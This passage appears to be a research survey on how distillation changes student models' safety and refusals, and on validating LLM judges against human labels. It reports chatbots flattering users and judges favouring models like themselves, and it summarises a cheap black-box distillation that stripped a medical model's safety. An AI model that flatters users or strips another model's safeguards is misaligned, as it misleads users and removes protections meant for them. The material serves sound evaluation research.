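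The benefit of distilling on plain text also depended on the test format. In the first SORRY-Bench format, the Qwen student distilled on plain text looked slightly safer than the original model. In a second format, it gave unsafe answers to 57.7% of requests, compared with 54.1% for the student distilled with the chat template and 44.9% for the original.

### Training on a safer teacher's refusals

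One possible remedy is to include dangerous prompts in the training data and let the student copy a cautious teacher. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), with OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. They trained three smaller chat models on its answers to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. The test used 3,150 separate prompts, also in ten languages, including some languages absent from the training data. GPT-4o judged 3.1% of the teacher's test answers unsafe.

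| | Original student | Trained on all the teacher's answers | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| **Gemma-2-2B** | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The middle column shows one representative run. Over repeated runs, Gemma averaged 19.7% and Qwen 8.6%, both clearly worse than before, while Llama's change was not statistically significant. Some individual languages improved slightly. Llama, for example, improved by two or three percentage points in four languages. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

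The last column suggests one cause. A language model classified about 57% of the teacher's answers as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" answers, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully without giving harmful help. When Zhang and colleagues removed the boundary answers from the training set, Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been originally, and Gemma lost less safety. A small student may learn to engage with sensitive prompts without learning the judgement that made the teacher's answers safe. Removing those answers also shrank the training set by at least a third, so a comparison with removing the same number at random would make the case stronger.

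Zhang and colleagues do not report how often student and teacher agreed, but the unsafe rates set limits on it. Before training, Gemma and the teacher must have matched in whether their answers were unsafe on at least 91.9% of the test prompts. After training, when Gemma's unsafe rate averaged 19.7%, they could have matched on at most 83.4%. Training on the teacher's answers therefore made this student less like its teacher on dangerous prompts. This change would show up in a test made up entirely of such prompts but would barely affect raw agreement in a test of mostly harmless ones.

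Student models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, have had mixed safety results. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a distilled R1 model did worse on every safety test than it had before distillation. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested six distilled models in Chinese. They were 2.17% less accurate than their base models at identifying risky content, but they gave harmful responses somewhat less often.

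Safe final answers may also come with unsafe reasoning. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), students trained on R1's safe responses still produced harmful ones. The reasoning that preceded R1's safe responses contained five risky patterns, including a failure to recognize that the request was dangerous. Discarding every example with such a pattern would have left only 6.6% of the data.

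### A student that agreed more and was less safe

Budathoki and colleagues also give safety and task scores for each model without measuring how often student and teacher agree. Jahan and Sun (2025) do report an agreement figure in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*. Their teacher was Meditron-7B, a medical model, and their student was Llama-3 8B. They trained the student on the teacher's answers to 25,000 harmless medical questions, for about $12. They then gave 50 dangerous medical requests to the teacher, the trained student and the original student, and used a safety classifier to judge the answers. The trained student gave 43 unsafe answers, the teacher 33 and the original student 23.

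The student and teacher received the same verdict on 40 of the 50 requests. This count and the totals determine all four cells of the comparison. The same calculation works for the original student, which matched the teacher on 34 requests.

| | Both unsafe | Only student unsafe | Only teacher unsafe | Both safe | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original student** | 20 | 3 | 13 | 14 | 68% | 0.38 |
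| **Trained student** | 33 | 10 | 0 | 7 | 80% | 0.48 |

Training raised both raw agreement and kappa while the number of unsafe answers nearly doubled. The trained student answered unsafely on every request where the teacher did, and on ten more. Jahan and Sun conclude that the trained student diverged from the teacher and the original student more than those two diverged from each other. This holds for its divergence from the original student but not from the teacher, since the trained student and the teacher disagreed on ten verdicts, while the teacher and the original student disagreed on 16.

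The result is very different when responses are labelled by whether they give a substantive answer or refuse. The teacher answered 14% of the requests, the original student 78% and the trained student 94%. The trained student and the teacher therefore made the same choice between answering and refusing on at most 20% of requests. The classifier labelled 33 of the teacher's responses unsafe, but only seven of the teacher's responses counted as answers. At least 26 of the flagged responses must have counted as refusals, which makes the classifier's verdicts on the teacher doubtful.

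On a larger set of 5,000 harmful prompts, the trained student was again the least safe, with 65.3% unsafe answers. The teacher (48.9%) and the original student (47.7%) were almost level, so their order is less certain.

The student in this experiment did not agree closely with its teacher even on harmless prompts, so the experiment is not an example of near-perfect agreement hiding a failure. Jahan and Sun describe the student's fidelity as strong, but on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, it scored 0.42 against the teacher, lower than the original student's 0.50. Another measure of similarity rose slightly, from 0.32 to 0.35. The student had picked up little of the teacher's way of answering, so close imitation can't explain its loss of safety.

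### Transferring refusals without copying everything

Distillation can also make a student safer. In the clearest example, the student hardly resembles its teacher on ordinary prompts. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) made the teacher from the student's own starting model, using a steering vector called the refusal direction. This vector is the average difference between the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless instructions. The resulting teacher refused almost everything, including a question about how to clean a showerhead.

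The student then wrote answers to 100 harmful prompts, and the teacher scored them token by token. The loss covered only 50 vocabulary tokens, such as "sorry" and "illegal", chosen because the refusal direction made them much more likely. The teacher's other preferences had no direct effect on training.

Across seven safety tests, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 4.6% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.9% to 0.9% for Qwen3-4B. The two Llama students improved less, from 5.3% to 4.1% and from 3.8% to 3.5%. Average scores on general tasks changed by less than one point. But a different method of choosing tokens produced a list full of formatting marks, and one Llama student's rate of unsafe answers on one test rose from 1% to 75%.

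On 805 harmless prompts, the teachers refused 95% to 100%, the students 1.2% to 4.0%, and the original models 1.4% to 2.2%. Li and colleagues don't report agreement, but these rates mean that each student agreed with its teacher on whether to refuse for at most 8% of the prompts. A developer who ranked students by agreement on ordinary traffic would have rejected the best ones. The refusal rates of the two Qwen students nearly doubled, but from a very low level.

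*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang et al., 2026) examines whether safety survives later training. The teacher was a small model whose original training data included refusals and rewritten versions of unsafe web pages. The student, an ordinary model of the same size, wrote responses to prompts from that safety data while the teacher scored each token. The student and a control then received the same conventional safety training. Further training on mathematics problems raised the share of unsafe answers by 5.0 percentage points for the distilled student and 11.6 for the control.

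The distilled student also averaged 48.2% on general tasks, above its teacher's 27.4%. Shang and colleagues judge their method by safety and task scores, and a close copy of the teacher would have lost that advantage. They cite the multilingual and medical studies as evidence that training on teacher-written answers can reduce safety, and prefer on-policy distillation.

A stronger teacher does not reliably produce a safer student. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) combined seven reasoning models as teachers with six non-reasoning students, some larger than some of the teachers. The teachers reasoned about written safety policies before answering, and the students trained on the filtered reasoning and answers. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers, but some were poor at making particular students safe. Small teachers also reduced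 students' general ability more than larger ones did. The largest student lost about half its score on general tasks after training on the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

The students were inconsistent even on a single prompt. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request, the students answered safely more than half the time on many of the requests they had first answered unsafely. A single safe answer can also be misleading. If a student answers a request unsafely 10% of the time, one sample will probably be safe, but there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight will be unsafe. Measuring agreement on one answer per prompt can therefore miss failures even on the prompts tested.

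When the trained student gave unsafe answers, it tended to behave more as it had before training. The KL divergence between it and its starting model was lower on those answers than on safe ones. This divergence does not measure fidelity, because it leaves out the teacher. The researchers selected, from each set of eight answers, the one on which the student's internal activity least resembled the starting model's. This reduced unsafe answers by 28% to 35% on three tests, but it also lowered scores on two general tests by 8% and 11%, which is more than the "minimal loss" they describe.

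### Small changes to an input

Researchers had studied a related problem in image classifiers. Lamb, Brunel and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Knowledge Distillation*, asked whether a teacher and student that agree on an image still agree when it changes slightly. They call an image x an adversarial disagreement example if

teacher's label for x = student's label for x, but teacher's label for x′ ≠ student's label for x′

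for some altered image x′ within a set distance ε of x. In one case, both networks correctly read a handwritten digit as a 3. After a change of no more than 0.1 to any pixel, the teacher still read a 3 and the student read an 8. Raw agreement on the original images counts this pair as a match.

Lamb and colleagues measure this risk as the largest gap δ between the two networks' probabilities for any option, anywhere within distance ε. A search for bad cases gives a lower limit on δ, since it may miss a worse one. A mathematical approximation of both networks gives a guaranteed upper limit. If the teacher's first choice leads its second by more than twice that upper limit, the student must make the same choice throughout the region. For example, if the upper limit is 0.1 and the teacher gives its top two options probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, the student must agree with the teacher.

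The experiments used small images of digits, clothes and everyday objects. Such a guarantee is much harder to give for a chatbot, partly because there is no agreed measure of distance between two requests. Translation changes every word of a request while preserving its meaning, yet the distilled students in the multilingual study were much less safe in some languages than in others.

### Equal answers from different computations

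A student can reach the same answers as its teacher by a different method, which is one reason their agreement may not carry over to new inputs. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared GPT-2 (124 million parameters) with its distilled version (82 million) on predicting the next number in a sequence. They disabled each network's components one at a time and kept those whose removal weakened the model's preference for the correct number by at least 20%.

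The student relied more heavily on fewer components, some of which combined functions that were separate in the teacher. One teacher component that tracked earlier numbers had no counterpart in the student. Both models preferred the correct number, but the teacher typically made it about 450 times as likely as a repeat of the last number, while the student made it about 40 times as likely. The researchers found similar reorganisation in two other pairs, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and its 4-billion-parameter student. They also propose a score that compares the components of two models, weighting each component by how much it affects the result. The study shows that the mechanism can change, but none of the tasks involved safety, so it does not show that such changes weaken refusals.

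Budathoki and colleagues provide more direct evidence by comparing each student's refusal direction before and after distillation. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. After distillation with the chat template, the similarity was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama, compared with at least 0.97 for all three after distillation on plain text. Gemma's internal separation between harmful and harmless prompts also fell by half with the chat template but barely changed with plain text.

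Although the Llama student distilled on plain text kept its refusal direction almost intact, at 0.97, and separated harmful from harmless prompts as well as before, its rate of unsafe answers on HarmBench rose from 12% to 30%.

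## How graders are checked against human labels

An LLM judge or a trained classifier produced many of the unsafe-answer rates in the experiments above, so those rates are only as accurate as the grader. If a grader's labels match human labels often enough on a small sample, developers usually rely on it to score thousands of answers that no person reads.

The gap between the grader's later scores and the ones people would have given depends on how often the grader makes each kind of error and on how many of the answers are acceptable, so the developer can't predict that gap from the agreement figure.

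### From an agreement figure to a pass rate

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on questions about safety regulations that the public had sent to South Korea's fire agency. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was correct and sufficiently complete by comparing it with the agency's official reply. To check GPT-4o's grading, people also graded a set of answers that GPT-4o itself had written.

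| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| **Judge: incorrect** | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge and the people both accept 61.2% of answers and both reject 27.1%, so they agree on 88.3%. People accept 72.0% overall and the judge accepts 62.1%, so chance agreement is 0.720 × 0.621 + 0.280 × 0.379 = 0.553. Kappa is therefore (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or 0.74.

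The judge rejects 10.8 / 72.0 = 15% of the answers that people accept, but it accepts only 0.9 / 28.0 = 3.2% of those that people reject. Because nearly all its errors are wrongful rejections, its pass rate is ten percentage points too low. If the same number of disagreements had been split evenly, the pass rate would have been the correct 72.0%, but kappa would have been 0.71, slightly lower than the actual judge's.

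Chae and colleagues attribute much of the judge's strictness to brief official replies. The judge treated these replies as complete and tended to mark down answers that gave more detail.

### When most answers are acceptable

The legal answers included many bad ones, so they tested whether the judge could reject bad answers. Test sets often contain few. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Human experts had found about 7.5% of the feedback invalid. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

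A judge exactly at those two limits would agree with the experts on 0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25 = 91% of the feedback, while a judge that accepted everything would agree on 92.5%. Kappa for the first judge is 0.24.

Such a judge is also poor at telling models apart. The experts accepted 95.4% of the feedback from Claude 3 Opus and 86.5% of the feedback from GPT-4. If its error rates were the same for both models, the judge would accept 95.0% and 93.2%, reducing a gap of nearly nine percentage points to less than two.

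Adding judges helped only a little. A majority vote of all 14 rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting any feedback that at least four judges voted against raised this to 30.9%, while still accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

Published validation figures vary widely. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and compared raw agreement in 13 of them. It ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83. One study had a raw agreement of 0.80 but a kappa of 0.59, a gap that Li and colleagues attribute to one rating dominating. Those two figures imply a chance agreement of about 51%. An even split between two ratings would give 50%, so their explanation works only if the scale had more than two ratings.

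### Correcting for a grader's known errors

If a developer knows a grader's two error rates, a simple formula can correct its pass rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the judge's pass rate is the sum of the good answers it rightly passes and the bad ones it wrongly passes:

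judge's pass rate = sensitivity × true pass rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true pass rate)

Solving for the true pass rate gives

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the legal judge, the formula gives (0.621 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.850 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.72. This matches the human figure exactly because the error rates came from the same answers. The formula is useful for answers that nobody has labelled. When GPT-4o had to rely on documents found by a search system, the judge passed 44.0% of its answers, which the formula raises to 49.9%. A much smaller model answering without documents passed 6.6% of the time, which the formula lowers to 4.1%. When nearly all the answers are bad, the 3.2% of bad answers that the judge wrongly passes outnumber the good answers it wrongly rejects. The judge therefore understates true pass rates above about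 18% and overstates those below it.

The correction assumes that the human labels are right, that the developer has measured both error rates precisely, and that those rates still hold for the new answers.

Imprecision often limits this correction in practice. The formula divides by Youden's J, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when J is small. The judge of student feedback with rates of 96% and 25% has a J of 0.21, so an error of one percentage point in its measured pass rate becomes an error of nearly five points after correction.

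Even a good judge can leave wide uncertainty. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly matched 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched three of the other 94. If it then called 10% of new pairs similar, correcting for these error rates would put the true share at an estimated 8.1%. With six wrong matches instead of three, the estimate would be 4.5%.

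The uncertainty grows when a developer compares two conditions and corrects each separately. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), this correction reduced an apparent difference of 11.3 percentage points to 3.2. The interval around the corrected figure ran from −14.6 to +19.7, so the data could not show which condition was better.

The formula fails when a judge reports no defects. The corrected defect rate is then zero or negative, whatever the judge's error rates, so only human review can reveal the problem. In one batch of conversations with a customer-transaction agent, described in *Catching One in Five* (2026), the judge reported no defects, but human reviewers confirmed 23.

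The assumption that error rates stay the same is harder to check. One judge in the health-care review, Claude Opus 4.6, had a kappa of 0.78 with people when it checked medical concepts, but 0.24 when researchers had altered the concepts. The judge may have missed many of the alterations, but a change in the mix of labels could also lower kappa this much, as in the earlier example where kappa fell from 0.90 to 0.26 while the error rates stayed fixed. Measuring the judge's two error rates would distinguish these explanations, and a developer would also need them to correct the judge's scores.

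A version of the correction worked well for Jain and colleagues, although they call stable error rates a strong assumption. They used human labels for five models to help estimate all the judges' error rates and all the models' true pass rates together. The largest error in a predicted pass rate was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single judge. All the models were giving feedback on the same programs, which probably helped.

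Another method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't require fixed error rates. In its simplest form, the estimate is the human pass rate on a labelled sample, plus the judge's pass rate on all the answers, minus the judge's pass rate on the sample. If people pass 72% of the sample, and the judge passes 62% of it and 60% of all the answers, the estimate is 70%. The labelled sample must be drawn at random from the answers under study, so each new model needs its own human labels.

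### Choosing a judge to compare models

Developers often care less about a model's exact score than about which of two models is safer. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that J is then the right measure of a judge. Suppose the judge is looking for policy violations. Its reported violation rate is

reported rate = false positive rate + J × true rate

In a comparison of two models, the false positive rate cancels out, and the reported difference is J times the true difference. If 10% of one model's replies are violations and 20% of another's are, a judge with a J of 0.6 will report a difference of six percentage points on average.

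They give the example of two judges tested on 1,000 replies, of which 83 were violations.

| | Violations caught | False alarms | Accuracy | J | Reported violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge A** | 63 of 83 | 133 of 917 | 85% | 0.61 | 19.6% |
| **Judge B** | 47 of 83 | 69 of 917 | 90% | 0.49 | 11.6% |

Accuracy and the F1 score favour Judge B. J and balanced accuracy favour Judge A, which Collot and colleagues consider the correct choice. Judge A shrinks differences less, but its reported rate is further from the true violation rate of 8.3% and is noisier because of its many false alarms.

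That noise removes almost all of Judge A's advantage in this example. With n replies from each model, the random error in the reported difference is roughly √[2 × reported rate × (1 − reported rate) / n]. Dividing J by √[reported rate × (1 − reported rate)] therefore measures how easily each judge can detect a small difference between models near this violation rate. This ratio is 1.55 for Judge A and 1.53 for Judge B, so Judge B would need about 2% more replies to do equally well. At a fixed violation rate, the ratio ranks judges in the same order as the Matthews correlation. A developer might still prefer Judge A because it misses fewer violations.

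Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulations in which they used each measure to choose the best of three judges for ranking five models. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for F1 averaged over both labels, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for ordinary F1. The simulation drew each judge's true and false positive rates at random between zero and one, so half of the judges flagged harmless replies at a higher rate than violations. Developers would rarely consider such judges, so the advantage of balanced accuracy among plausible candidates could be larger or smaller than these figures suggest.

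The formula for the reported rate also explains how a judge can rank models correctly even if it gets every model's score wrong. As long as J is positive and the judge's error rates are the same for every model, the judge preserves the models' order on average. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 judges, including two simple text-matching rules, on nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. One rule checked whether the reference answer appeared in the model's reply. Its agreement with people was only 0.64 by Scott's pi, but its ranking of the nine models correlated at 0.99 with the human ranking.

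The scores themselves were less reliable. Thakur and colleagues report that judges with over 90% agreement could still give a model a score more than ten percentage points from the human score. This is impossible on a single set of answers, because the difference in scores can't exceed the share of answers on which the judge and the humans disagree. The agreement figures are presumably averages over the nine models, and agreement must have been lower for the models with the largest differences. A developer should therefore check agreement for each model separately. Judges with a pi above 0.80 stayed within about five points of the human scores.

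More recent models show the same pattern. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots flatter users, pose as human or encourage emotional dependence. Claude Opus 5.5 broke the rules in 28.5% of checks when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge and in 41.2% when GPT-5.4 was. A violation rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which judge produced it, although any two of the three judges tested ranked the models almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.96.

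Rankings are less reliable when two models are close, because even a small difference in a judge's error rates between them can decide the result. This can happen if the judge scores models similar to itself too highly. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) measured how often statistical tests on judges' scores find a difference where there is none. On rating scales, the risk of such false positives was highest when agreement was at levels usually described as "almost perfect", and it returned to normal only above 0.99. This held for most agreement statistics. A plausible reason is that a very consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a slight bias towards one model looks statistically significant.

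### Whether human labels are the truth

Collot and colleagues reject using kappa and similar statistics to choose a judge. Those statistics measure whether two raters are consistent with each other, whereas a developer wants to know whether the judge is right. They argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. They also object that kappa depends on how common each label is.

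Human labels are not ground truth. In one study in the health-care review, a judge matched at least one expert on 83% of items but the majority on only 51%. Part of that gap exists because matching any one of several experts is easier than matching most of them, but it also means that the experts often disagreed.

Errors in the human labels also affect J, and they make it depend on the prevalence of harmful answers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and a person flags 90 of them along with 45 of the 900 harmless ones. A perfect judge flags exactly the 100 harmful answers. Measured against the person's labels, it catches 90 of 135, or 67%, and appears to raise ten false alarms, so its J is 0.66. If half of the answers were harmful and the person's error rates stayed the same, its J would be 0.85.

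Kappa doesn't solve this problem. In the first case it is 0.74 for the perfect judge, which is just as misleading. Collot and colleagues are right that correcting for chance adds little once the labels are reliable, but a developer has to establish that they are, usually by having several people label the same answers and seeing how often they agree.

### Human agreement as a yardstick

Researchers increasingly compare how well a judge agrees with people to how well people agree with each other. If two experts have a kappa of 0.75 on a difficult task, it would be unreasonable to demand 0.95 from a judge. By this standard the legal judge did poorly, with a kappa of 0.74 compared with 0.88 between two human raters.

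*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared its judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another. Five experts labelled 135 items for each of three grading tasks without seeing the judge's verdict or the model's name. On one task, deciding whether a formula that a model had written from memory matched a published law, the judge's kappa with the experts' majority verdict was 0.77, and kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. On another task, the judge's kappa was 0.82, at the bottom of the experts' range of 0.82 to 0.91.

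This comparison slightly favours the judge, because a majority verdict contains fewer slips than one expert's labels and is easier to match. It is fairer to compare the judge with individual experts, which gave kappas from 0.66 to 0.88. Thakur and colleagues' comparison instead favours the humans, because their human agreement of 98.5% compares each person with a majority vote that includes that person's own vote.

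The experts' sample also contained similar numbers of items at each level of the judge's scores. This is a good way to test rare verdicts, but the developer can't read the judge's error rates directly from such a sample. If researchers had sampled equal numbers of the legal judge's passes and failures, the judge would have seemed to pass 78% of the good answers instead of 85%. To recover the 85%, they would have to weight each group by how often the judge gives that verdict.

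Some judges agree with people more than people agree with one another. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) compared 54 judges on 1,994 answers that three people had also scored. The average kappa between two people was 0.801, and the highest for a judge was 0.813. *Judge's Verdict* calls the few judges with unusually high agreement "super-consistent" and notes that the pattern could mean either greater reliability or an oversimplified reading of the task. A difference of 0.012 is too small to support a firm conclusion, but a judge can agree with people more than they agree with one another because it is more accurate than they are. Two people with the error rates in the example above, who err independently, would have a kappa of only 0.56 with each other, while the perfect judge has 0.74 with each of them.

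A judge can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still distort the scores. Suppose two people each pass 72 of 100 answers and disagree on 12, six in each direction. A judge might also disagree with each person on 12 answers, but always by failing answers that the person passed. Agreement would be 88% in every case, but the judge's pass rate would be 60% instead of 72%.

Pooled agreement can also hide individual rules on which a judge does poorly. In its first check, the EUDAIMONIA judge agreed with people on 86.7% of comparisons (kappa 0.71), and people agreed with one another on 88.9% (kappa 0.76). Huang, Zhu and colleagues then ran a second check with 20 new replies for each of the nine rules. On whether a reply flattered the user, two people agreed 90% of the time, but the judge agreed with them only 70% of the time. Twenty replies is a small sample, but the two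 other judges did even worse, at 65%. The benchmark's finding that models broke the flattery rule in 54% of checks is therefore much less certain than the pooled figures suggest.

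## Models and graders that share errors

A grader that wrongly passes a few bad answers does limited damage if its errors are unrelated to the model, but often they are related. The model and its grader may make the same mistakes, or training may have taught the model to write answers that the grader approves. Either way, the two agree on wrong answers, and the developer sees a high score.

### How a shared mistake becomes a pass

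Suppose a judge has no answer key and marks an answer correct if it matches the judge's own. The judge is right on 900 of 1,000 four-option questions, and it grades two models that are each right on 600. One model's errors are unrelated to the judge's. The other's are similar, and it is wrong on 80 of the 100 questions the judge gets wrong. When a model and the judge are both wrong, the unrelated model picks the judge's wrong option a third of the time and the similar model picks it 60% of the time.

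| | Right answers the judge rejects | Wrong answers the judge passes | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unrelated errors** | 60 of 600 | 13 of 400 | 55.3% |
| **Shared errors** | 20 of 600 | 48 of 400 | 62.8% |

The models are equally accurate, but the judge puts them 7.5 percentage points apart.

The 60% figure is realistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, compared with a third for random choices. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement must come from wrong options that look plausible, but a judge that chooses the same wrong option will still pass the answer.

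Kim and colleagues then used one strong model at a time as the judge, grading the other models against its answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong.

Goel and colleagues put 8,707 questions to 39 models, once as multiple choice and once as free text. Nine judge models then decided whether each free-text answer was right, without seeing a reference answer. The multiple-choice results gave each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge, measured by CAPA, which adjusts agreement for accuracy. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accurate models also tend to resemble capable judges, so the researchers controlled for accuracy. The correlation fell to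 between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%).

A judge without a reference answer has to rely on what it learned in training, so the arithmetic above would produce some of this correlation even if the judge didn't favour similar models. The correlation therefore shouldn't be read as favouritism. The study also can't show causation, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without changing its abilities.

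### Students judged by their own teacher

Distillation can create this kind of similarity directly, because developers often use the same strong model to write the training data and to judge the result. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two small models on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against one another. For each pair of teachers, the researchers calculated the percentage by which a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeded its average win rate across both teachers. A student that wins 60% of comparisons with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other averages 50%, so its score is 20%.

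The score was between 16% and 28% in the four comparisons that involved Gemini, and close to zero in the two between GPT-4o and Llama. A teacher therefore doesn't always overrate its own student. The size of the effect may depend on how much the two judges' preferences differ. Without human labels, the win rates can't show which judge was wrong.

In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges from four model families all favored candidates from their own family. Accounting for how probable the judge found each text removed 61% of this effect. A student trained on its teacher's text writes text that the teacher finds probable, so a teacher may favor its student partly for the same reason.

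### When the shared answer is right

A judge that prefers its own answers may do so because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on problems with known solutions. On one set of mathematics problems, when exactly one of the two answers was correct and the judge Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own, its answer was the correct one about 97% of the time.

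But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, the same judge still chose its own 86% of the time. These two figures are compatible because the judge's answer was seldom the wrong one. If a judge's answer is right in 95 of 100 comparisons, it can choose its own answer in all 95 and in four of the other five, and 96% of those choices will still be correct. The average is high even though the judge is almost useless on the problems it can't solve. The judge chose its own wrong answers less often when it reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

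Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, doubt that much of this is self-preference. They replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and in many cases judges chose the substitute nearly as often. They attribute about 90% of the self-preference measured in earlier work to judges' uncertainty on questions they find hard. Even if they are right, developers still have a problem, because the judge passes a wrong answer in either case. If the substitute answer contained the same mistake as the judge's own, the comparison would also subtract the effect of that shared error from the measured self-preference.

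### Better models make more similar errors

More accurate models tend to make more similar errors, which limits how much using a judge from another company can help. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. Errors were more similar in the more accurate groups, even after adjusting for accuracy with CAPA. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern after accounting for developer and model size.

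Similarity also limits what one model can learn from another. In weak-to-strong training, a larger student learns from the labels of a smaller supervisor. Goel and colleagues tested this with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The students started at 75.1% accuracy, their supervisors averaged 79.2%, and the students reached 82.5% after training. Students gained more from supervisors whose errors were unlike their own, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. The correlation weakened to −0.35 when the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, so most of the raw relationship probably reflects how much better the supervisor was. The remaining correlation still fits the idea that a supervisor is most useful on questions it can answer and the student can't. On test cases that the supervisor got right but the student would have missed even after training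 on correct labels, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42% of the time.

### What a panel of judges adds

Developers often let several judges vote. Suppose there are two panels, and each judge in both gives the wrong verdict on 20% of answers. In the first panel, the judges err independently. In the second, every judge gets the same 15% of answers wrong, perhaps because those answers repeat a common misconception, and the judges err independently on the rest.

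| | One judge wrong | Majority of three wrong | Majority of nine wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent errors** | 20% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| **15% of answers fool every judge** | 20% | 15.8% | 15.0% |

Adding more judges cannot bring the second panel's error rate below 15%. Its nine judges are unanimous on 64% of answers, and almost a quarter of those unanimous verdicts are wrong.

Researchers summarise the loss as an effective number of judges. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the average of their votes is as noisy as that of

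effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. A hundred judges with that correlation would be worth 2.5.

The panel's nine judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If the judges had made errors at the same rates but independently, the panel would have been right on about 94% of the 1,000 items. It was right on 72.0%, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two other data sets, the best judge was right more often than the panel. The panel was unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them, so unanimity was still good evidence, but far weaker than it would have been from nine independent judges.

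Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But the effective number of votes was about the same on a more ordinary test of comparing two responses. A developer needs labels to find out which judge is best, and without them, using a panel at least avoids the risk of picking a bad one. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, a panel of 21 judge configurations was worth only 2.6 votes but still outperformed every individual judge.

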